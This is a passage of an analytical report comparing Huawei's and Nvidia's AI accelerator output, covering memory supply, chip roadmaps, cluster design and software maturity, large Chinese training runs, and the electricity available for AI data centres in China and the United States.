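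Epoch splits the computing power gap between Nvidia and Huawei's domestic supply into memory and calculating speed per gigabyte of memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much calculating speed per gigabyte, which multiply to a total gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times as CXMT expands and wastes less, but Nvidia's speed per gigabyte grows to nine times Huawei's, so the total gap is still about 100 times. Extra memory will therefore help Huawei less each year unless its processors also improve.

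McGuire predicted that Huawei would fall further behind, and Epoch shows the gap halving, but they measure different quantities. McGuire counted all of Huawei's chips, which started from a high level because of the foreign stockpile. Epoch's 200-fold gap covers only what Chinese HBM can support, which starts from almost nothing.

### Memory bandwidth narrows the gap

Inference often depends more on memory bandwidth than on calculating speed, and Huawei is less far behind on bandwidth. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the calculating speed of Huawei's 950DT but only twice the memory bandwidth, at eight terabytes a second against four.

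Epoch also converted each company's output into H100-equivalents of memory bandwidth. Counting only Chinese HBM, Huawei ships 0.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028, or 1.4% and 3.2% of Nvidia's total. Nvidia's total is 71 times Huawei's in 2026 and 32 times in 2028, compared with roughly 200 and 100 times for calculating speed. Counting all 1.5 million Ascends, including those with foreign or ordinary memory, raises Huawei's 2026 figure to about 1.1 million, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's output.

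Memory bandwidth matters more than calculating speed to a company that mainly wants to serve users, and Huawei looks about 40% stronger on bandwidth than on speed. That doesn't make Huawei competitive in volume. The advantage may also fade, since Epoch expects Nvidia's bandwidth per gigabyte of HBM to go from level with Huawei's in 2026 to almost three times as high by 2028.

Chips also run slower in practice than their rated speed, and the gap seems to be larger for Huawei's. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, though its rated speed is about 80% as high, according to McGuire. If all of Huawei's 2026 chips fell short by the same proportion, their 880,000 H100-equivalents would perform like 660,000. Nobody outside Huawei has published a comparable test of the 950. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that tests of the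 950DT had gone well, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*.

### An earlier roadmap and a higher price

On 17 September 2026 Huawei brought forward its next generation of chips. The Ascend 960DT will arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early. The company plans to release the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists the specifications:

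| Chip | Planned release | 8-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter 2027 | 2 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.2 | 384 | 38.4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 288 | 19.2 |

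The new dates are a sign of strength in chip design. Epoch and McGuire both expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027, because the 950 would still be Huawei's best for most of the year. With the 960DT on sale, Nvidia's best chip would be just under nine times as powerful on 4-bit numbers. The 960DT would also be the first Huawei chip to match the H200 on paper, a little over three years after Nvidia released it. Tom's Hardware rates the H200 as twice as fast as the 960DT, but only by assuming that the H200 can skip calculations involving zeros.

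A launch date does not indicate how many chips Huawei can make. While HBM is scarce, the 960DT could even reduce the total computing power Huawei produces. It has 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT that Epoch expects Huawei to sell this year, but is only twice as fast. If Huawei moved a fixed supply of HBM from the 950DT to the 960DT, it would make a third as many chips, with a third less total computing power, though each chip could hold more of a large model.

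The 960PR could add more to production volume. Its memory bandwidth is only a quarter of the 960DT's, which suggests that Huawei will again use something slower than standard HBM, though it hasn't named the type. Epoch had seen no sign in Huawei's plans that it would do so. Each 960PR would count as about one H100, so a million of them in 2028 would double the output that Epoch attributes to Chinese HBM that year, to about 2% of Nvidia's.

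DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The size of the order suggests that DeepSeek finds the chip useful, but it wants them for running models and still relies largely on Nvidia chips for training. The order would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. The 160,000 chips have the same combined rated speed as about 80,000 H100s, or some 21,000 of Nvidia's average 2026 chips.

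Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were in short supply. A company trying to win buyers from Nvidia would have little reason to do this if it could make more chips, so the increase mainly reflects scarcity. It also makes the 950DT a worse value compared with Nvidia's B300. Epoch assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and about $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the two chips offered equal bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offered 3.4 times the computing speed per dollar. If Epoch's figure was the old price, the 950DT would now cost $32,000, and the B300 would offer 1.6 times the bandwidth per dollar and 5.4 times the speed per dollar.

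Xu of Huawei said the company lacked the capacity "to even satisfy the demand in China" and would send only limited quantities abroad. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C had sold out by August. But selling out is weak evidence that the controls are working, because Nvidia can't meet demand for its chips either. The two companies differ in how much each sells before running out.

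Xu also claimed, without offering data, that Ascend "should" have a larger share of the Chinese market than Nvidia. IDC put Nvidia's share at 34% and Huawei's at 28% in the first half of 2026. But Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44% in a year, while Huawei's had risen from just over 300,000, so Xu could be right by the end of the year.

### Other designers, Chinese and American

Chinese vendors shipped 1.65 million accelerators in 2025, or 41% of their home market. Huawei shipped about half of these. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, came second with about 265,000, followed by Baidu's Kunlunxin and the independent designer Cambricon with around 116,000 each.

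Their growth since then has been uneven. IDC's market shares for the first half of 2026 imply that T-Head sold about 140,000 chips, Cambricon 100,000, Kunlunxin 80,000 and Hygon, another domestic designer, 60,000. At that pace, T-Head would sell only slightly more chips in 2026 than in 2025. Cambricon would sell about 200,000, well above its 2025 total but short of the 300,000 it had hoped for. Smaller companies are growing fast from a low base. Moore Threads more than doubled its revenue in the first half, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Its revenue was $257 million, about the price of 6,400 Nvidia B300s.

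Most of these chips are weaker than Huawei's. McGuire rates Cambricon's best chip at 80% of the A100, which is about a quarter of an H100. If the four companies' 380,000 chips averaged that speed and sales continued at the same pace, they would add about 190,000 H100-equivalents over the year, bringing China's output to roughly 1.1 million. The speed is a guess for T-Head, Kunlunxin and Hygon, but doubling it would raise China's total by less than 1% of Nvidia's output.

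Success for these companies won't always add to the national total, because they compete with Huawei for HBM. Epoch expects Huawei's share of CXMT's output to fall from 75% to 65% by 2028 as the other companies take more, so a chip Alibaba makes may replace one Huawei would have made.

DIGITIMES forecast in April that Chinese vendors would ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136% from 2025, giving them about 13% of the world market. That growth rate implies shipments of about 900,000 in 2025, far below IDC's figure of 1.65 million, probably because DIGITIMES leaves out cheaper cards. A 13% share of chips could still be less than 4% of computing power, because the average Chinese chip is much slower.

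The American total also leaves out chips from Google and AMD. McGuire estimated that Google made around three million AI chips in 2025, with about 34% of the total computing power of Nvidia's output. If Google kept that ratio in 2026, the two companies would produce about 31 million H100-equivalents, and China's 1.1 million would be 3.5% of their total. Including AMD's chips would lower China's share slightly. However, not all of Nvidia's output is used by American companies. Nvidia sells to customers around the world, including the data centres in Southeast Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies.

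## How can more chips and more electricity replace better chips?

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs into one machine that is faster on paper than Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 NVL72, though it draws about four times as much electricity. This method works only while a country has more chips to add. Each added chip also uses scarce memory and makes the system harder to run.

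### Chips or power, whichever runs out first

Two equations describe the trade:

- Useful computing power = number of chips × rated speed per chip × utilisation
- Power drawn = number of chips × watts per chip × overhead

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into real work. Overhead accounts for the network, cooling and other equipment around the chips. If a 1,000-watt chip needs another 500 watts for this equipment, the overhead is 1.5.

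The number of chips appears in both equations, so an operator can keep adding chips until it runs out of either chips or power. A hypothetical site with 100 megawatts for computing could run about 49,600 Nvidia chips in GB200 systems, with a combined rated speed of 124 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is a thousand petaFLOP/s). The same site could run about 68,400 Ascends in CloudMatrix systems, with a combined speed of 53 exaFLOP/s. Power is the limit in both cases, so more electricity would allow more computing.

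Now suppose the operator can get only 30,000 Ascends. They draw 44 megawatts, so the other 56 go unused. Doubling the site's power supply would not add any computing capacity.

Plentiful electricity makes inefficient chips worth running. An operator short of power may switch off an old chip to free up power for one that does more computing per watt. If it is short of chips instead, it will keep both running.

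### CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's rack

The best-known comparison of the two systems is *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Tom's Hardware reproduces its main figures in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Speeds are for calculations with 16-bit numbers, and power includes networking and storage.

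| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Rated speed (petaFLOP/s) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| HBM capacity (TB) | 13.8 | 49.2 | 3.6 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |
| Watts per teraFLOP/s | 0.81 | 1.87 | 2.3 |
| Watts per TB/s of bandwidth | 252 | 455 | 1.8 |

The SemiAnalysis article gives slightly worse ratios for Huawei than the table does, with 4.1 times the power and 2.5 times the power per unit of speed. The table's figures are consistent with one another, and the difference is too small to affect the argument.

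Each Ascend has 31% of the Nvidia chip's rated speed and draws 1.5 kilowatts of system power, compared with 2.0 for the Nvidia chip. Matching one Nvidia chip takes 3.2 Ascends, which draw 4.7 kilowatts. This assumes both chips reach the same share of their rated speed. If the Ascends fell as far short as the 910C did in DeepSeek's test against an H100, it would take 4.3 of them and about three times the electricity of the Nvidia chip.

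Most of the inefficiency comes from the chip rather than the network around it. Epoch AI lists the 910C at 752 teraFLOP/s and 700 watts, and Nvidia's B200 at 2,250 teraFLOP/s and 1,000 watts, so the B200 on its own computes about 2.1 times as much per watt.

The extra electricity costs little compared with the chips. Tom's Hardware puts power prices in some Chinese regions at $56 per megawatt-hour in 2025. At that price, a CloudMatrix running all year would use about $275,000 of electricity, roughly $155,000 more than Nvidia systems with the same rated speed. If each Ascend cost $20,000, the chips alone would cost $7.7 million, so the extra electricity would cost about 2% of that each year.

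The main drawback of using more chips is the memory they need. Each Ascend carries eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so matching one Nvidia rack takes about 1,850 stacks, compared with 576 in the rack itself. Huawei's stacks are an older and smaller type, but the method still uses more of the component that China finds hardest to get.

Nvidia's progress is also increasing the number of Huawei chips needed to match each Nvidia chip. Matching one of the new Rubin chips on 8-bit numbers would take 17 to 18 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, the generation in the GB200. If so, Huawei would need a comparable gain to keep the power gap from growing.

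### Moving data between chips

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among many chips, which must constantly exchange partial results. With weaker chips, engineers must divide the model into more pieces, which adds exchanges. While a chip waits for data, it draws power but does no useful work.

Adding chips therefore brings diminishing returns. Suppose a training step spends half its time on calculation and half on communication. Doubling the chips might halve the calculation time but leave the communication time unchanged, so the step would take three-quarters as long. The operator would have doubled its chips and electricity to get a third more work done in the same time. Engineers can avoid some of this loss, but not all of it, by giving each chip more data per step.

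Huawei put most of its engineering effort into connecting the chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two layers of switches that connect all 384 chips and let every chip send at full speed at once. Crossing from one server to another reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds under a microsecond of delay. Each Ascend chip's link carries 0.4 terabytes a second, against 0.9 for an Nvidia chip's, but Huawei's system has so many chips that its total bandwidth is 2.1 times that of Nvidia's system.

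Nvidia's fast network connects only the 72 chips inside one rack. Epoch AI calculates that bandwidth per chip drops ninefold beyond the rack, from 900 gigabytes a second to 100, so the software has to keep the heaviest traffic inside it. Huawei's design connects 384 chips on its fast network, so a job that needs more than 72 chips and fewer than 384 might run more smoothly there.

Huawei wants to go much further, with systems it calls SuperPoDs. Epoch AI compares them with Nvidia's:

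| System | Chips on the fast network | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | Shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | Late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 | Late 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | Second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 | 2028 |

The chip counts aren't directly comparable, because Huawei can't build a bottleneck-free network for thousands of chips. The Atlas 950 groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in the full system. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while data crossing the system passes through several shared links that other traffic may be using. Each chip can send 1.0 terabyte a second into the network, but a distant chip may receive the data much more slowly. Huawei hasn't published the figures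 that would show how much slower, such as the bandwidth between two halves of the machine.

On rated speed, 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips equal about 470 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, or six and a half Nvidia racks. To reach that speed, Huawei has to manage more than a hundred times as many chips as one Nvidia rack holds.

### Failures

A system with more chips breaks down more often, and in training a single failed chip can stop the whole job. Engineers save the state of the model at intervals and restart from the last copy. If, hypothetically, each chip fails once in 50,000 hours, a run on 10,000 chips stops every five hours, while a run on 32,000 weaker chips with the same total speed stops about every hour and a half. If each stop takes 15 minutes, the first run loses 5% of its time and the second loses 16%.

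Optical links add to the risk. CloudMatrix uses 6,912 optical transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back, because its 16 racks are too far apart for the copper cables Nvidia uses inside a rack. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with optical links in 2022 but dropped it because, according to Patel and colleagues, it cost too much, used too much power and was too unreliable. Huawei can't do without such a system because its chips are slower than Nvidia's.

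Failures do less harm in inference. If one system goes down, the operator can send its users to another.

### Software, and DeepSeek's attempt to train R2

Programmers control Nvidia's chips through a software platform called CUDA, which Nvidia has refined since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, arrived more than a decade later. Developers often describe it as unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their code.

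The best-known failure to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips was DeepSeek's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing three sources, that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use the chips after it released its R1 model that January. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) quotes the newspaper as reporting "persistent technical issues" when DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on them. Huawei's engineers helped, but the team still couldn't complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Huawei's for inference and delayed the model.

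The story depends entirely on one newspaper's unnamed sources, though it fits with DeepSeek's continued reliance on Nvidia for training. Epoch AI treats it as evidence that CANN is immature. Faulty chips or slow links could also have contributed, and the outcome alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart. The outcome does show that official encouragement and extensive help from the manufacturer were not enough in 2025.

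Better software can get much more work out of the same chips. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute did further training on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns), using CloudMatrix hardware. With the published open-source settings, the chips ran the model's calculations at only 11.67% of their rated speed, and communication took up 52% of their working time. The team changed how it divided the model, overlapped communication with calculation, and rewrote the slowest routines. These changes raised the speed to 34.22% of the rated figure, almost three times what it had been.

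*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu team, reports a similar result for an earlier model. Utilisation rose from 18.9% on 4,000 Ascend chips to 30.0% on 6,000. Using 1.5 times as many chips at 1.6 times the utilisation gave 2.4 times the throughput.

Huawei also took part in the Shenzhen work, according to Tom's Hardware, so both results come from teams with a stake in them. The gains are also large partly because the starting point was so poor. But they suggest that software was a large part of the problem, and software is the one weakness here that export controls do little to stop China from fixing. The Ascend 950 should also help, because Huawei has added support for CUDA's style of programming.

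### Work that suits many weak chips

Weaker chips are best suited to inference, because separate systems can serve different users without communicating. Inference also relies heavily on memory bandwidth, where the Ascend's electricity disadvantage is smaller. It uses 1.8 times as much electricity as Nvidia's system per unit of memory bandwidth, compared with 2.3 times per unit of computing power.

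Zuo and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek's R1. Each Ascend 910C produced 1,943 tokens (pieces of words) a second while keeping the wait between tokens below 50 milliseconds. DeepSeek's own service averaged 1,850 per Nvidia H800. The comparison somewhat favors Huawei, because its researchers chose the length of the requests, while DeepSeek's figure comes from its deployed service. But the 910C seems able to compete with a chip that Chinese companies were buying in 2023. Giving each user faster output is harder. When the researchers cut the permitted wait to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens a second, a little over a quarter of the previous rate.

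Mixture-of-experts models also suit weak chips. Their designers divide much of the network into "experts", and the model sends each token to only a few of them. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. On CloudMatrix, Zuo and colleagues could spread the experts so widely that each processor die held just one, while DeepSeek's H800s each held three. A weak chip running one small expert can keep up with a strong chip running several.

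This arrangement needs a lot of communication, mostly in tiny messages. Huawei says 96% of them are two bytes long, so the number of messages a chip can handle each second matters, rather than the bandwidth of its link. In the Shenzhen profile, traffic between experts took under 8% of the chips' working time. Most of the delay came from combining partial results across chips and passing data from one stage of the model to the next.

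Chinese developers can also design a model to suit the chip. The Pangu team simulated about 10,000 designs and found that Ascend chips calculate quickly relative to their memory and link bandwidth. This favours models with wide layers, which do more arithmetic for each byte moved. The team settled on 256 small experts because 512 brought little extra gain.

Using more chips in place of better ones works worst for the largest training runs. These keep tens of thousands of chips working on one problem for weeks, more than any of Huawei's fast networks can connect, so some of the traffic has to use slower links. Every delay or breakdown then affects all the chips. Chinese companies have mostly divided their work accordingly. ByteDance and Tencent, for example, planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training.

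### Large models trained on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have nevertheless trained large models without Nvidia chips. iFlytek claimed the first, Spark 3.5, in January 2024. The state-owned operator China Telecom has made a similar claim for a model with 1 trillion parameters, according to Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips*. Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, with 718 billion parameters, followed in May 2025. In January 2026 the start-up Z.ai released an image model trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip* (2026). These runs were small by frontier standards. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that Huawei's disclosed runs had used several thousand chips, while the largest runs elsewhere used hundreds of thousands.

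The strongest evidence so far is LongCat-2.0, which the delivery company Meituan released on 30 June 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them per token. Meituan trained it on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model yet to complete training on Chinese-made chips. Meituan's model description, *LongCat-2.0*, says the run covered more than 35 trillion tokens with "no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes". If that is accurate, Meituan kept a cluster of this size stable, which DeepSeek reportedly couldn't do a year earlier.

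The claim is arithmetically plausible. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so this run needed about 10²⁵ operations. Chips as fast as the 910C would need about 12 million chip-hours at 30% utilisation, which fits Meituan's statement that the run took "millions of accelerator-hours". A cluster of 50,000 such chips could finish in about ten days.

By the same estimate, the run used only about a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the Biden administration had proposed controlling a model's weights. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy the whole cluster for more than three months, with failures and delays along the way.

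Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Meituan didn't name the chipmaker, and The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* noted that the model wasn't yet available for independent testing when the company announced it. Publishing the weights wouldn't show which chips were used to train the model. Still, the run would have needed only a small part of China's yearly accelerator output, and the Shenzhen and Pangu results make the necessary utilisation plausible.

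## Does China have more electricity to spare for AI than the United States?

China has far more electricity to spare. Its power stations could supply many times what its AI data centres use, and new data centres there have little trouble connecting to the grid, while many American developers wait years. This suits Huawei, which makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. But electricity is a small part of what an AI chip costs over its life, so cheap power helps Chinese companies less than the difference between the two grids suggests.

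### Generation and demand

In 2024 China generated over 10,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity, more than twice as much as the United States, according to Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. China also had three times the US generating capacity, which is the most power a country's plants can produce at one moment.

Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI Race* (2026) reports that China added 543 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, projects that China will add more than 3,400 GW over the next five years, almost six times as much as the United States. That implies the United States will add about 115 GW a year, roughly a fifth of what China added in 2025.

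Chinese demand is growing quickly too, but data centres cause little of the growth. The forecasts of total demand in the table below come from the Chinese energy agency, as reported in Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026), and from its American counterpart, as reported in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected the growth in data centres' electricity use in *Energy demand from AI*, and BloombergNEF calculated the shares.

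| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Expected growth in total demand (TWh a year) | About 600 in 2026–2030 | 53 in 2026, 131 in 2027 |
| Growth in data-centre use, 2024–2030 (TWh) | 175 | 240 |
| Data centres' share of demand growth, 2024–2030 | 6% | 38% |
| Data centres' share of total demand in 2030 | 2% | Almost 7% |

Recent data fit this pattern. Chinese internet data services used 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026, up 44% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026). They accounted for about 6% of the growth in China's total consumption, about half as much as electric-vehicle charging. In the United States, data centres caused around half of the 2% rise in demand in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. That is roughly 40 TWh, a large increase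 for utilities that had little reason to build during decades of flat demand.

China's data centres may grow much faster than these forecasts assume. Wilson (2026) reports in *China's data centres to consume more power than South Korea by 2030* that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie has raised its forecast of their electricity use in 2030 from 479 TWh to 774 TWh, four times the present level. On that forecast, they would account for nearly a fifth of the annual growth in China's electricity demand and compete with factories and electric cars for new supply, though they would still use only about 6% of the country's electricity.

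### Why added capacity overstates usable supply

China's power capacity grew by 10.9% in the year to October 2026, and solar and wind made up about three-quarters of that growth, based on official figures in WAM's *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). A solar farm reaches its rated capacity only around midday in good weather, and produces nothing at night. The average Chinese power plant ran for only 2,406 hours between January and October, or about a third of the time, which was 214 hours fewer than a year earlier.

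At that rate, the 543 GW that China added in 2025 would produce about 180 GW on average. The true figure is lower, because solar and wind farms run less than the average plant. Even half of that 180 GW would cover the 68 GW of average output needed to supply another 600 TWh a year. China is therefore adding enough electricity over the year, but not always when or where people need it.

Much of China's best sun and wind is in the far west, while most factories and AI users are in the east. When transmission lines are full or supply exceeds demand, grid operators tell solar and wind farms to cut their output, which is known as curtailment. Reuters reports that China curtailed 6.6% of its solar power in the first half of 2025, up from 3.9% a year earlier. In Tibet the rate was 34%. Beijing is building high-voltage lines and aims to be able to send more than 420 GW from west to east by 2030.

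Firm capacity, which operators can call on at any hour, is a better measure of what China has to spare. The reserve margin is the amount by which capacity exceeds peak demand. David Fishman, a Shanghai-based energy consultant, puts China's at 80% to 100%, compared with roughly 15% in the United States, according to Quartz's *Experts warn U.S. grid limits could hand AI advantage to China*. Analysts at Goldman Sachs estimate that by 2030 China's spare capacity will be more than three times the power demand of all the world's data centres.

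A rough calculation supports the Goldman estimate better than Fishman's. Excluding solar and wind, China has about 2,120 GW of capacity, mostly coal and hydropower. Its consumption averaged about 1,170 GW in the first half of 2026. If peak demand is 30% higher, at around 1,520 GW, this capacity exceeds it by about 40%. Holding back a 15% reserve, as in the United States, would leave about 360 GW free. The IEA expects the world's data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 GW, so Goldman's "three times" that demand would be about 325 GW. The real surplus is smaller in dry seasons, when hydropower output falls, and it isn't all near the data centres.

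Most of this spare capacity burns coal. The IEA expects coal plants to supply about half of the electricity for China's AI data centres by the end of the decade, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*.

### China's western data centres and power subsidies

In 2021, China's government began moving data centres to Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and other regions with plenty of energy, under a plan called "Eastern Data, Western Compute". This made sense because sending data through optical fibre costs less than sending electricity through long power lines. Companies built many data centres there, but connections to the east proved too slow for work that needs an immediate response. Reuters reported in July 2025 that some of the country's data centres were using as little as 20% of their capacity.

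Congested networks and poorly planned sites are probably a bigger problem for western data centres than distance. A signal takes only about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through fibre and back, which a chatbot user would hardly notice. Better engineering could fix the networks and sites, but until then western sites are best suited to training, where nobody is waiting for an answer. Huawei's weaker chips are best suited to inference, so the policy of moving data centres west doesn't fit well with the policy of using Chinese chips. Wood Mackenzie still expects more data centres to move west.

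Local governments have also subsidised electricity for data centres. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that the subsidies were cutting energy bills by up to half for some of China's largest data centres. Technology companies had complained to regulators about the cost of the extra electricity that most Huawei and Cambricon chips use. *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, from the German China research institute MERICS, describes the subsidies as an incentive to use domestic chips, which would make them mainly a way to create customers for Chinese chipmakers.

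### What is slowing American data centres now

In the United States, both power plants and data centres face long queues to connect to the grid. The plants waiting at the end of 2024 had nearly twice the capacity of all those already running. Some utilities have told data centres that a connection will take years. Fishman says that connecting a new data centre in China is "a non-issue".

Texas has gone further and paused connections. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to join the state's grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT, which runs the grid, stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. It also delayed its first group study of large power users (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

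In September Abbott halted environmental permits for data centres too. The state began issuing them again on 16 November, which led to reports that the freeze was over. But as of 28 November, The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* had found no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. ERCOT is due to report its findings by 10 December.

The 474 GW of requests in Texas is about five times the grid's record demand, but it is a poor guide to what developers will build. In September ERCOT excluded 302 GW from its first study and conditionally placed only 66 GW in its top tier. The chairman of the state's utility commission had already said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Even so, 66 GW is nearly three-quarters of the record.

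Connection delays, the Texas pause and equipment shortages are slowing construction today. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling* argues that power supply, "not silicon", now determines how quickly companies can add AI computing power. This probably overstates the role of power, since the IEA's November outlook also cites shortages of memory and advanced chip packaging, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

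### The forecast shortfall and ways around it

Morgan Stanley has revised its forecast of the power shortfall at American data centres. It earlier estimated that they would be 44 GW short between 2025 and 2028. In September 2026 it put the gap at 32 GW through 2028, about 34% of what developers would need, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Broadcom shielded as AI power crunch hits chip supply chain*. That figure allows for on-site generators and fuel cells. Scenari Economici's *Allarme di Morgan Stanley* reports a further revision to 38 GW in late October, but the workarounds it lists don't add up to that total. The bank also thinks the gap could reach 68 GW by 2029, according to ANI's *AI race may depend more on access to power, infrastructure*. These figures compare developers' plans with expected supply, so the gap would also shrink if developers cancelled projects.

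The main workaround is to generate power on site with natural gas. By August 2026 developers had planned about 180 GW of gas plants linked to American data centres, but most of these may never run. In April the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimated that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas might power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images showed land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the on-site projects.

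On-site plants are also expensive. The IEA calculates that a developer must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and because of the resulting shortage, an on-site plant may not be ready any sooner than a grid connection.

Batteries store electricity but don't generate it. The power an AI data centre draws can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, and batteries smooth out these swings. They could also let a data centre take less from the grid at busy times in return for being connected sooner. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to install 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

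American companies can also build abroad. Morgan Stanley expects 14 GW of their demand to move to Asia by 2030 and has cut its forecast of the American share of world computing capacity from 60% to 55%, according to ANI's *Morgan Stanley cuts US global computing share forecast to 55 pc*. The bank doesn't think other countries have enough power to make up for the American shortfall.

### What cheap power is worth

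An Ascend 910C in Huawei's CloudMatrix, drawing 1.5 kilowatts, would use about 52,600 kilowatt-hours over four years of continuous use. At 6 to 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost roughly $3,200 to $5,300, plus somewhat more for cooling. If the chip costs $20,000, the electricity without cooling adds 16% to 26% to that cost.

The table compares the cost of one Nvidia chip in a GB200 system with the cost of the 3.2 Ascends needed to match its rated speed. The costs are based on prices of $40,000 for the Nvidia chip and $20,000 for each Ascend, plus four years of electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

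| | One Nvidia chip | 3.2 Ascends | 3.2 Ascends, power bill halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $40,000 | $64,000 | $64,000 |
| Electricity | $4,200 | $9,900 | $4,900 |
| Total | $44,200 | $73,900 | $68,900 |

A subsidy that halves the electricity bill removes nearly all of the extra electricity cost that Chinese companies complained about to regulators. But it lowers the total cost by only 7%, and the Ascends still cost $24,000 more than the Nvidia chip. The chip prices are rough estimates, but electricity would remain the smaller cost unless Ascends were several times cheaper.

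China's lower power prices have a similarly modest effect. Industrial users there pay about 30% less than Americans on average, according to Bank of America analysts cited by Reuters. If an American operator paid 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and a Chinese one paid 7, the Chinese operator would save about $1,600 on each Ascend chip over four years, or 8% of the price of a $20,000 chip.

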